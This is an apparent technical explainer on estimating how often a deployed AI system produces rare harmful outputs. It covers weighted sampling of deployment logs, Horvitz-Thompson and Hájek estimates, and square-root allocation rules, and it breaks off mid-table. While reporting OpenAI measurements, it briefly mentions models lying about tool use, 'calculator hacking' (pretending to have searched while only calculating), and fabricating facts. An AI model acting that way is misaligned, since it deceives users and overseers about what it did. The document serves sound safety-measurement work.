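# Estimating how often an AI system produces rare harmful outputs by weighted sampling of its deployment log

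## The rate to be estimated and what uniform sampling costs

Weighted sampling of a deployment log is a method for estimating how often an AI system produces harmful outputs when such outputs are rare. A developer or outside auditor starts from the log, the stored record of the system's answers to real users. The log may hold many millions of outputs, and the reviewer can review only a few thousand. If every output is equally likely to be picked, the sample usually contains very few harmful outputs, or none. The reviewer therefore gives suspicious-looking outputs a higher chance of being picked, records each output's chance, and corrects for the uneven selection afterwards. For example, a harmful output that had a one-in-fifty chance of being picked counts as fifty.

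The statistical methods come from survey sampling and are much older than chatbots. Online platforms already use them to measure how much rule-breaking content their users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Pinterest has run daily for more than a year.

Very small rates matter because AI systems have so many users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations from one week on Anthropic's Claude.ai. It reports severe potential for disempowering users, for instance by distorting their picture of reality, at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it estimates that about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorting reality.

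### The log, the label and the rate

Let N be the number of outputs in the log, and let Y be the number of those that are harmful. An output is harmful if it breaks the written policy that the audit applies. The rate to be estimated is Y divided by N, which describes only outputs that already exist. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a different quantity, the chance that a given prompt would produce harm if someone ran it again, by generating new outputs.

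The auditor doesn't know Y at the start and has to pay for a label to learn whether an output is harmful. A label is the verdict of a human reviewer or a judge model (a language model that reads the output and applies the policy). Labels can be wrong, but the auditor would have to sample even if they were all right, because each one costs money and the log is far too large to label in full.

A screening score is an automatic estimate of risk, from a small classifier for example. It takes much less work to produce than a label, so the developer can compute one for every output in the log. The score influences which outputs the auditor reviews but never replaces a label. Dobi and colleagues follow the same rule at Pinterest, where the scores come from models that normally help enforce the platform's policies. If those scores also determined which content was labeled a violation, any change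 to the models' thresholds would look like a change in the amount of harmful content.

The rate also depends on what the auditor counts as one unit. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user rates are higher because a single message is enough to include a user in the weekly count, while all of that user's ordinary messages lower the message rate. These percentages describe signs in what users wrote and do not directly measure harmful replies, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

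No fixed factor converts a rate from one unit to another. Suppose 100 million replies belong to 20 million conversations of five replies each, and 2,000 of the replies are harmful. If every harmful reply is in a different conversation, 10 in every 100,000 conversations contain harm, which is five times the rate per reply. If the harmful replies instead fill 400 conversations completely, the two rates are equal. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates monthly conversations starting from OpenAI's weekly share of users, so it cautions that one user may have several matching conversations.

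The right unit to count depends on the question. Dobi and colleagues want to know what users experienced, so they count views, and a violating post with a million views weighs a million times as much as one with a single view. For a chatbot log, the simplest unit is a single reply, which is what "output" means from here on.

### An example log

An example log contains N = 100 million outputs, of which Y = 2,000 are harmful, so the rate is 0.002%, or 2 per 100,000. The developer has computed a screening score for every output and sorted the log into three bands.

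| Band | Screening score | Outputs | Harmful outputs | Harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | high | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| B | middle | 980,000 | 600 | 61 |
| C | low | 99,000,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Whole log | | 100,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

The auditor can see the scores and the size of each band, but not the last two columns. The budget is 20,000 labels.

The screening score in this example is good but far from perfect. Band A makes up 0.02% of the log and contains 60% of the harmful outputs. However, 94% of band A is harmless, and 200 harmful outputs have scores as low as those of 99 million other outputs.

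An estimate for the whole log requires some labels from every part of it. Band A is exactly as large as the budget, so the auditor could review all of it but nothing else. This would find 1,200 harmful outputs but wouldn't show how many remained in the other two bands. Those bands contain 800 here, but the results from band A would be the same if they contained 80 or 8,000.

### What a uniform sample finds

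The obvious way to cover the whole log is uniform sampling, in which every output has the same chance of review. With 20,000 labels for 100 million outputs, that chance is 1 in 5,000. The expected number of harmful outputs in the sample is 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.4. The probability that the sample misses all 2,000 is

(1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 ≈ e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

Two in three audits would therefore find no harmful outputs. Such a result still puts an upper limit on the rate, but the limit is loose at this sample size.

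The remaining third of audits are not much more accurate, because they overestimate the rate. In about 27% of audits, the sample contains exactly one harmful output. That output stands for 5,000 in the full log, so the estimated rate is 5 per 100,000, two and a half times the true rate. In about 6%, the sample contains two or more, and the estimate is at least five times too high. Every possible estimate is therefore wrong by at least a factor of 2.5. Uniform sampling is still unbiased, because the high estimates offset the zeros and the average over many repeated audits equals the true rate, but that is little help to an auditor who can pay for only one audit.

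*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that an estimate of a tiny probability is useful only when its error is small compared with the probability itself. An estimate of zero fails this standard badly. It is wrong by only 0.002 percentage points, but that is the entire rate.

The usual measure of precision is the relative standard error: the typical spread of the estimate over repeated samples, divided by the true value. For a rate p and n uniformly sampled outputs, *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives it as

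relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n p)) ≈ 1 / √(n p).

The product n p is the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. Precision depends on this number, so labeling more outputs helps only by finding more harmful ones. When the expected number is 0.4, the relative standard error is 158%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harmful outputs at any small rate, which means labeling five million outputs if the rate is 2 per 100,000.

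Five million is slightly too many, because the formula treats the log as endless. In a finite log, an output with a label no longer adds any uncertainty, and the sample here would cover almost a twentieth of the log. If every output has the same sampling probability π, the relative standard error is

√((1 − π) / (π Y)).

Setting this to 0.1 with Y = 2,000 gives π = 1/21, which requires about 4.8 million labels, nearly 240 times the budget. At one minute per output, one person working full time would need about two months to label the 20,000 outputs in the budget and about 40 years to label 4.8 million.

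Even a relative standard error of 20% requires about 1.2 million labels. Just to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output requires about 150,000.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers can use samples of this size when a judge model supplies all the labels. The largest published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) set out to forecast, before release, how often a new model would misbehave. They sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after each sampled turn, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked each new reply against 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate to lying about tool use. The forecast for each category was the share of replies the judge flagged. After release, the team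 applied the same judge to a sample of the new model's real traffic and compared the two rates.

The second measurement is a uniform-sampling audit of a deployment log. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models of the GPT-5 series, after excluding several kinds of traffic. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each earlier model.

The forecasts were often close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For categories whose real rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and did not beat it on average.

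The table below shows seven of the categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 assistant turns from Williams and colleagues. The last column gives the number of uniformly sampled labels needed for a 10% relative standard error at the realised rate, without the correction for a finite log.

| Category | Forecast rate | Realised rate | Labels for 10% error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 31,000 |
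| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 91,000 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 256,000 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 284,000 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 629,000 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 million |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 million |

A sample of several hundred thousand conversations is more than enough for the common categories, but even 700,000 are far too few for extremism and self-harm. The example log's rate of 2 per 100,000 is lower than the rate of either of those two categories.

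The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. The forecast used the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so the predicted rate corresponds to three or four flagged replies, whereas the true rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have corrected. An auditor who samples real outputs from an existing log avoids this problem because nothing has to be simulated.

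The study also calculated the lowest rate at which it could reliably detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would catch any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The resulting threshold is 0.00286%, or about 3 per 100,000, which corresponds to an average of 20 occurrences in the sample. Harm at the example log's rate would fall below this threshold, with an average of 14 occurrences in such a sample and fewer than 10 in roughly one sample in nine.

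Outside auditors usually have no access to a developer's log, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They took about 100,000 of them, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the flagged rates in 19 categories with the rates in real traffic. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude), which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that mostly concern agentic work, where the model uses tools to carry out longer tasks, as in the other categories. WildChat contains little such work.

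Sheahan and Carroll also mention a rate of 0.003%, but only as the rate at which a behaviour has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. This is a weaker claim, because one appearance proves that the behaviour exists but provides very little information about how common it is.

OpenAI has continued to use the method for new releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy, before counting any safeguards outside the model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The judge flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts for serious misaligned behaviour, against 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts have relative standard errors of about 17% and 12%, precise enough to conclude that the newer model did better on these tasks,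 at least by the judge's assessment. Astra's rate of serious flags was about 30 times the example log's rate of 2 per 100,000, at which the same number of tasks would have produced about one flag.

For much rarer failures, enlarging a uniform sample soon becomes impractical, even with a judge model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest that future versions could skew the sample towards conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correct for the skew.

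The example log has plenty of room for that kind of improvement. If 20,000 outputs are sampled uniformly and labeled, about 19,800 of them come from band C, which contains a tenth of the log's 2,000 harmful outputs. About 196 come from band B, and about four come from band A, which contains 1,200 of the harmful outputs.

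## Drawing the sample and weighting it back to the log

Suppose that instead of sampling uniformly, the auditor reviews one output in 40 from band A, one in 350 from band B and one in 6,000 from band C.

| Band | Sampling probability | Weight | Expected labels | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1/40 | 40 | 500 | 30 |
| B | 1/350 | 350 | 2,800 | 1.7 |
| C | 1/6,000 | 6,000 | 16,500 | 0.03 |
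| Whole log | | | 19,800 | 32 |

The sample should contain about 32 harmful outputs, compared with 0.4 under uniform sampling. Nearly all of them come from band A, so the raw share of harmful outputs in the sample is about 160 per 100,000, or 80 times the true rate. The weights correct for this. Some sampling probabilities are better than others, but the auditor draws and weights the sample in the same way whichever are chosen.

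### One pass over the log

Poisson sampling makes a separate random decision about every output. A program reads through the log once and does the following for each output:

1. It computes the sampling probability π from the screening score.
2. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. It keeps the output for review if u is no larger than π, and otherwise skips it.
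4. If it keeps the output, it stores π alongside it.

For an output in band B, π is 1/350, or about 0.0029. The program skips the output if u is 0.41 and keeps it if u is 0.0017. The auditor starts labeling only after the pass, so the labels cannot influence which outputs are in the sample. The stored π must be the one the program used, because a wrong π gives a wrong weight.

Wang, Zou and Wang (2022), in *Sampling with replacement vs Poisson sampling*, point out that Poisson sampling needs only one π at a time. This helps when the log is spread over many machines or the full list of probabilities does not fit in memory. Sampling with replacement needs all the probabilities at once and can pick the same output twice. They also show that Poisson sampling gives more precise estimates when the sample is a sizeable share of the data. When the sample is only one output in 5,000, the two methods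 are about equally precise.

Because the decisions are independent, the number of outputs the program keeps varies from draw to draw. The expected number is the sum of the sampling probabilities, which is 19,800 here. The variance is the sum of π(1 − π), which gives a standard deviation of about 141. The budget has another 200 labels in reserve, which is enough in about 92% of draws.

If the sample is still too large, the auditor can buy a few more labels or thin the sample at random, for example by keeping each selected output with probability 0.99 and multiplying every sampling probability π by 0.99. Dropping the outputs that look least harmful would change the sampling probabilities by unknown amounts.

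### Fixed-size samples and reservoirs

*Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) describes Poisson sampling's random sample size as its major drawback and notes that practitioners often prefer a fixed size. With three bands, the auditor can easily fix the size by using stratified sampling, drawing exactly 500, 2,800 and 16,500 outputs at random from the three bands.

A fixed sample size is much harder to arrange when every output has its own score and π. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, call this problem "far from being simple" and mention several dozen proposed methods. The variance is also harder to calculate, because it depends on how likely each pair of outputs is to enter the sample together. Under Poisson sampling, that probability is the product of the two outputs' inclusion probabilities.

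Reservoir sampling is a common way to draw a fixed number of items, m, from a stream of data. The program holds m items in memory and replaces some of them as it reads more of the stream. Dobi and colleagues use a weighted version at Pinterest. Each piece of content has a priority w, which rises with its views and its risk score. The program draws a random number u for each piece, computes −log(u)/w, and keeps the m pieces with the smallest results, so pieces with a higher priority are more likely to be kept.

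These priorities are not sampling probabilities, and the exact probabilities are hard to compute. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, gives an example with four items, priorities of 1, 1, 1 and 2, and a sample of two. Probabilities proportional to the priorities would be 0.4 for each of the first three items and 0.8 for the fourth. The actual probabilities are 0.433 and 0.7. An auditor who assumed 0.8 would give the fourth item too small a weight and, on average, count it as seven eighths of an item.

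The discrepancy matters less when the log is much larger than the sample. Dobi and colleagues store τ, the largest of the m results they kept, and use it to approximate each probability as 1 − e^(−wτ). Efraimidis also describes an older reservoir method, by Chao, that does make the probabilities proportional to the priorities, except for items so heavy that it always selects them. Poisson sampling is simpler for a log already in storage. Every π is exact, and the standard deviation of the sample size is less than 1% of its average.

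### The Horvitz-Thompson estimate

Once the labels are in, the auditor adds up the weights of the harmful outputs in the sample. This sum, written Ŷ, estimates the number of harmful outputs in the log. Dividing it by N gives the estimated rate:

Ŷ = Σ y/π over the sample,  estimated rate = Ŷ/N.

Most statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. Tillé and Wilhelm also name it after Narain, whose paper appeared a year earlier.

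Like the estimate from a uniform sample, this one is unbiased. To prove this, let I be 1 if the program selects an output and 0 if it does not, so that the expected value of I is π. The log itself is fixed and only the selection is random. Summing over all N outputs,

E(Ŷ) = E(Σ I·y/π) = Σ π·y/π
= Σ y = Y.

The screening score affects only π, the probability of drawing each output, which cancels when the estimate is averaged over all possible samples. A useless score, or even one that ranks the outputs backwards, therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The sample also doesn't have to resemble the log, and Tillé and Wilhelm call the idea that a sample should be a scale copy of the population "completely misleading".

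The proof holds only if every harmful output has a sampling probability above zero. The auditor doesn't know which outputs are harmful, so in practice every output in the log must have a chance of being sampled. If the auditor skipped band C, Ŷ would average 1,800 instead of 2,000, and labeling more outputs from the other bands would not correct the error.

### The variance of the estimate

The draws are independent, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. The variance of I is π(1 − π), and y² equals y because a label is either 0 or 1. Therefore

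Var(Ŷ) = Σ y²·π(1 − π)/π² = Σ y(1 − π)/π,

where the sums again cover the whole log. When every π is the same, this gives the formula for uniform sampling.

A harmless output has y = 0 and adds nothing to the variance. The number of harmless outputs in the sample changes from draw to draw, but it has no effect on the estimate because the auditor knows N and does not have to estimate it. Each harmful output adds (1 − π)/π, which is its weight minus one. For the example log:

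| Band | Harmful outputs | (1 − π)/π | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,200 | 39 | 46,800 | 3% |
| B | 600 | 349 | 209,400 | 14% |
| C | 200 | 5,999 | 1,199,800 | 82% |
| Whole log | 2,000 | | 1,456,000 | |

The standard error, which is the square root of the total variance, is about 1,207 harmful outputs, so the relative standard error is 60%. Uniform sampling with 20,000 labels has a relative standard error of 158% and would need about 137,000 labels to reach 60%.

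Band C contains a tenth of the harmful outputs but produces 82% of the variance. About 97% of samples include none of its 200 harmful outputs, and their estimates average 1,800, with a standard deviation of about 506. The other 3% include at least one, which adds 6,000 to the estimate and typically makes it about four times the true count. The average over all samples is 2,000, as the proof shows.

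The auditor cannot calculate the true variance, because it depends on harmful outputs that nobody has found. However, it is a total over the log, just as Y is, so the auditor can estimate it by the same weighting:

estimated variance of Ŷ = Σ y(1 − π)/π² over the sample.

This estimate is unbiased for the same reason as Ŷ. Tillé and Wilhelm give the general version, which sums over all pairs of sampled outputs and reduces to this one under Poisson sampling.

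### A sample worked by hand

Suppose the program selects 19,912 outputs and the reviewers find 30 of them harmful.

| Band | Outputs reviewed | Harmful | Weight | Added to estimate | Added to variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 488 | 28 | 40 | 1,120 | 43,680 |
| B | 2,841 | 2 | 350 | 700 | 244,300 |
| C | 16,583 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19,912 | 30 | | 1,820 | 287,980 |

Band A adds 28 × 40 = 1,120 to the estimate and 28 × 40 × 39 = 43,680 to the variance. The estimated total is 1,820 harmful outputs, with a standard error of √287,980 ≈ 537. As a rate, this is 1.82 per 100,000 with a standard error of 0.54. The two harmful outputs from band B account for 85% of the estimated variance, although the reviewers found 14 times as many in band A.

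The estimate is close to the true rate of 2 per 100,000, but its estimated standard error is less than half the true standard error of 1,207. Band C causes most of the real uncertainty but adds nothing to that estimated standard error, because all 16,583 outputs sampled from it were harmless. If one of them had been harmful, the estimate would have risen to 7,820 and its estimated standard error to about 6,000. The estimated variance is right on average, but here it is almost always much too small and occasionally far too large, so an interval based on the normal curve would be unreliable.

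### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The weights of all the sampled outputs, harmless ones included, add up to an estimate of N. In the worked sample the sum is

488 × 40 + 2,841 × 350 + 16,583 × 6,000 = 100,511,870,

about 0.5% more than the true 100 million. The Hájek estimate, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by this sum instead of by N. It gives 1,820 / 100,511,870, or 1.81 per 100,000 instead of 1.82.

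The Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimates can differ greatly when the outcome is common. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give an example with ten units, all with y = 1. Nine have a sampling probability of 0.5, and the tenth has one of 0.00001. If the sample contains the tenth unit and four of the others, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average is about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is exactly 1, because the tenth unit's huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

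The Hájek estimate's stability comes with some bias. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks rapidly as the sample grows, and that the Hájek estimate often has a smaller mean squared error than the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. It also notes that the bias may be large if the weights are strongly related to the outcome. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compares the two estimates on financial data with a known total. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate had about twice the average error, but its intervals were more reliable. With 5% of the Hong Kong data, they contained the true value 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.9% for Hájek.

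For rare harm, the advantage disappears. A weight of 6,000 is large compared with the 1,820 above the line but negligible compared with the 100 million below it, so dividing by the sum of the weights does almost nothing to dampen it. Khan and Ugander derive a variance formula that covers both estimates in large samples. For the Hájek estimate, it replaces y with y − p, where p is the true rate:

Σ (y − p)²(1 − π)/π.

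Expanding the square shows that the Hájek form can lower the variance by at most a fraction 2p, which is 0.004% in the example. It can also raise the variance, and in the example it raises it by about 0.01%, because each of the almost 100 million harmless outputs now contributes a tiny amount.

An auditor who knows N and is counting rare harm should therefore divide by N, which is simpler and exactly unbiased. The Hájek form is more useful for common outcomes or when the denominator is unknown. For example, an auditor who wants the harmful share of replies about medication may learn each reply's topic only by reviewing it, and must then estimate the total number of such replies from the sample too. For subgroups at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues likewise divide by the exact number of views where the logs supply it and by a weighted estimate where they do not.

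The Hájek form also helps with statistics that compare outputs in pairs or larger groups, because the weights then multiply and can become extreme. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this form can significantly reduce the variance here.

### Adding a model's predictions

*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the Hájek estimate equals the Horvitz-Thompson estimate minus a correction, which is the estimated rate times the relative error in the sum of the weights. In the worked sample, the correction is 1.81 × 0.5%, or about 0.01 per 100,000. This correction treats every output as equally likely to be harmful. Augmented weighting extends it by using a separate prediction for each output.

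Let f be a model's prediction of the label y, available for every output in the log. The augmented estimate of the number of harmful outputs is

Σ f over the log + Σ (y − f)/π over the sample.

The first sum is the model's own count of harmful outputs and needs no labels. The second uses the sampled labels to estimate how far that count is from the truth. Its expected value is Y − Σ f, so the predictions cancel and the total is unbiased even if the model is poor. The variance becomes

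Σ (y − f)²(1 − π)/π over the log,

which is small when the predictions are accurate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds an important condition: the model must not have learned from the same data that the auditor uses for the estimate. Otherwise its errors look smaller than they are, and the resulting intervals are too narrow.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this estimate with unequal sampling. A model predicts every label and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The sampling probability rises with that uncertainty, and the method mixes in some uniform sampling so that no probability becomes too small.

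To test the method, the researchers took labeled data sets, hid the labels, and revealed only some of them to the method. In the first test, they trained a model on half of a Pew Research Center survey to predict whether people approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 US election, based on traits such as age, education and political affiliation. They then estimated the approval rates from the other half. The census test estimated how income varies with age. The protein test measured the link between a chemical modification and disordered regions, using predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The table shows approximately what share of labels the method saved at equal interval width.

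| Quantity estimated | Saving over uniform sampling without predictions | Saving over uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | 25% |
| Age and income | 80% | over 60% |
| Protein modification and disorder | over 75% | 20–25% |

The 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The method can do worse than uniform sampling with predictions if the model is bad, as Zrnic and Candès found when they trained one on only ten survey responses. Updating the model after every 100 new responses solved the problem, and the method then needed roughly 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

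In the survey, most of the reduction in labels came from the predictions. If the full method needs 15% of the original labels to estimate Biden's approval rate, and this is 25% fewer than uniform sampling with predictions needs, then the predictions alone cut the requirement to about 20%, and unequal sampling cut it by only another five percentage points.

In the example log, the predictions barely reduce the variance. Suppose the model predicts, for every output, its band's true average rate, which is 0.06 in band A, about 0.0006 in band B and about 0.000002 in band C. In a band with Y harmful outputs and average rate f, the sum of (y − f)² is Y(1 − f). The variance therefore falls by 6% in band A, 0.06% in band B and 0.0002% in band C. Since band A contributes so little of the variance, the total falls only from 1,456,000 to about 1,453,000, or by 0.2%. Drawing a fixed number of outputs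 from each band would have practically the same effect, so the random size of a Poisson sample reduces precision very little.

If the model instead predicts the more likely label, as Zrnic and Candès do for yes-or-no questions, the augmented estimate is no better than the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. Even in band A, 94% of outputs are harmless, so a model that uses only the bands predicts "harmless" for the entire log. Every f is then zero, which makes the two estimates identical.

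A more detailed model could predict better within the higher bands, but even perfect predictions for every output in bands A and B would remove only 18% of the variance. The other 82% comes from the 200 harmful outputs in band C. For each of these, the model's prediction is almost 0 and the label is 1, so the error is almost as large as it would be with no prediction.

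## Setting the sampling probabilities

All of the variance in the estimate comes from the harmful outputs, so an auditor who knew which outputs were harmful would do best to select exactly those. But that auditor could simply count them, as Liu (2019) points out in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* when describing how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos. In practice, the auditor has only the screening score to judge which outputs are more likely to be harmful.

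Let p be the chance that a single output is harmful, given its score. In the example log, p is 0.06 in band A, about 0.0006 in band B and about 0.000002 in band C. We assume for now that the auditor knows these numbers, though in practice they have to come from a pilot.

### The square-root rule

Putting p in place of the unknown label y in the variance formula gives the expected variance:

Σ p(1 − π)/π = Σ p/π − Σ p.

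The last sum does not depend on π, so we need only minimize Σ p/π while keeping the expected number of labels, Σ π, equal to the budget n.

The solution follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers, the inequality limits the square of the summed products to at most the product of the two sums of squares. Take √(p/π) as the entries of one list and √π as the entries of the other. Each product is then √p, so

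(Σ √p)² ≤ (Σ p/π)(Σ π) = n Σ p/π.

Whatever the auditor does, Σ p/π cannot fall below (Σ √p)²/n. It reaches this minimum only when the two lists are proportional to each other, which means that π is proportional to √p:

π = c√p, with c = n / Σ √p.

Wang and colleagues give the same short proof in their 2026 paper on U-statistics, and Liu reaches the same rule with Lagrange multipliers.

An output that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should have only 10 times the chance of review, because labels have diminishing returns. If an output has probability p of being harmful and is sampled with probability π, raising π slightly reduces the expected variance by p/π² per additional expected label. When π = c√p for a constant c, that reduction is 1/c² for every output in the log, so shifting a little sampling probability from one output to another would not reduce the variance.

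Because a probability cannot exceed one, the auditor reviews every output for which c√p is above one, then applies the rule to the others with the remaining labels. The auditor repeats this step if it pushes more outputs over the limit. If the auditor instead cuts the large values down to one and leaves c unchanged, the expected sample is smaller than planned, as Wang and colleagues note in their 2022 comparison of sampling methods.

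Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a stronger result. They ask whether online comments become more toxic deeper in a thread, and they buy human labels to check the answers that language models give. They compare all unbiased designs with the same expected cost, including designs that change course as the labels arrive. If the model behind p is right, none has a lower variance than independent draws with

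π proportional to √(b² p(1 − p)/k), capped at one,

combined with an estimate that subtracts the model's predictions. Here b is the amount that one positive label adds to the total, and k is the cost of the label. If reviewing an output costs four times as much as usual, for instance because it is a long transcript, its sampling probability is half of what it would otherwise be. If the auditor counts views instead of replies, b is the number of views, and π rises in direct proportion to it.

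The factor 1 − p appears because the estimate uses predictions. If an output is certain to be harmful, its prediction is already exact and it needs no review, so π peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 1. Liu derives the same form for an estimate that divides by the number of items actually reviewed at each score level, and finds that the factor makes little difference when violations are rare. In the example log, it would move only about 17 of the 20,000 labels out of band A.

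In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Yue and Vance obtained intervals 0.75 times as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. Uniform sampling would need about 1.8 times as many labels to produce intervals as narrow as theirs. The possible gain is larger when harm is rare. In their data, at least 7.5% of the comments were positive, and part of the improvement came from the differences in b.

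One sample can also cover several kinds of harm. The auditor then minimises a weighted sum of the variances of their estimates, which makes π proportional to the square root of the sum of their chances, with the same weights. Dividing each variance by the square of that category's total gives equal importance to the relative error in each category. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were about 70 times as common as extremism, so a given chance of extremism would count about 4,900 times as much under the square root as the same chance of a fabricated fact.

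*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) derives a similar rule, with both a minimum and a maximum probability, for human audits of labels from language models. The minimum matters once the auditor has to estimate p.

### The allocation for the example log

To apply the rule, the auditor multiplies √p by the number of outputs in each band. This gives 4,899 for band A, 24,249 for band B and 140,712 for band C, or 169,860 in total. With 20,000 labels, c = 20,000 / 169,860 ≈ 0.118.

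| Band | √p | Sampling probability | Expected labels | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.245 | 1/35 | 577 | 34.6 |
| B | 0.0247 | 1/343 | 2,855 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.00142 | 1/5,975 | 16,568 | 0.03 |
| Whole log | | | 20,000 | 36.4 |

The sampling probabilities of 1/40, 1/350 and 1/6,000 in the worked sample were a rounded version of these. The variance is

169,860² / 20,000 − 2,000 ≈ 1,440,600,

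which gives a relative standard error of 60%, the same as for the rounded version.

An output in band A is about 30,000 times as likely to be harmful as one in band C, but its sampling probability is only 172 times as high. Band C therefore still receives 83% of the labels. It also contributes about 83% of the variance, because under the square-root rule each band's share of the labels is almost exactly its share of the variance.

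A relative standard error of 60% is still poor. Reducing it to 10% takes about 690,000 labels, found by solving 169,860² / n − 2,000 = 200² for n. That is a seventh of the 4.8 million that uniform sampling needs, but at one minute per output it is still nearly six years of full-time work. This audit would review 99% of band A, just short of the 100% cap. For a 5% error the cap applies, so the auditor reviews all 20,000 outputs in band A and divides another 2.5 million labels between bands B and C by the square-root rule. Uniform sampling would need about 16.7 million labels for the same error.

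A better screening score would also help, but not every improvement reduces the error much. The most valuable one for estimating a rate is to miss fewer harmful outputs. Suppose a new classifier kept all 1,200 harmful outputs in band A but halved the band to 10,000 outputs by moving harmless ones into band B. Outputs in band A would then be twice as likely to be harmful, yet the relative standard error for 20,000 labels would stay at about 60%. If the classifier instead swapped 100 of band C's 200 harmful outputs with 100 harmless ones from band A, the error would fall to about 46%, and the number of labels needed for a 10% error would drop from 690,000 to about 395,000.

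### Why sampling in proportion to risk fails

An intuitive choice is to make π proportional to p, so that an output twice as likely to be harmful is twice as likely to be reviewed. In the example log, this means π = 10p, which gives band A 12,000 labels, band B 6,000 and band C 2,000. The expected number of harmful outputs in the sample is about 724, compared with 0.4 under uniform sampling.

Yet the two designs have exactly the same variance. The chances p add up to Y = 2,000, so uniform sampling has π = n/N and proportional sampling has π = np/Y. Therefore

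uniform: Σ p/π = (N/n) Σ p = NY/n;  proportional: Σ p/π = Σ Y/n = NY/n.

Nothing in this proof depends on how good the screening score is. It holds for any log in which np/Y is never above one.

More generally, let π be proportional to p raised to some power a. Then

Σ p/π = (Σ p^a)(Σ p^(1−a)) / n.

Swapping a and 1 − a only changes the order of the two factors. Powers at equal distances on either side of one half therefore have the same variance, and the minimum is at one half itself. With 20,000 labels, the example log gives:

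| Power of p | Labels in A | Labels in B | Labels in C | Harmful outputs found | Relative standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (uniform) | 4 | 196 | 19,800 | 0.4 | 158% |
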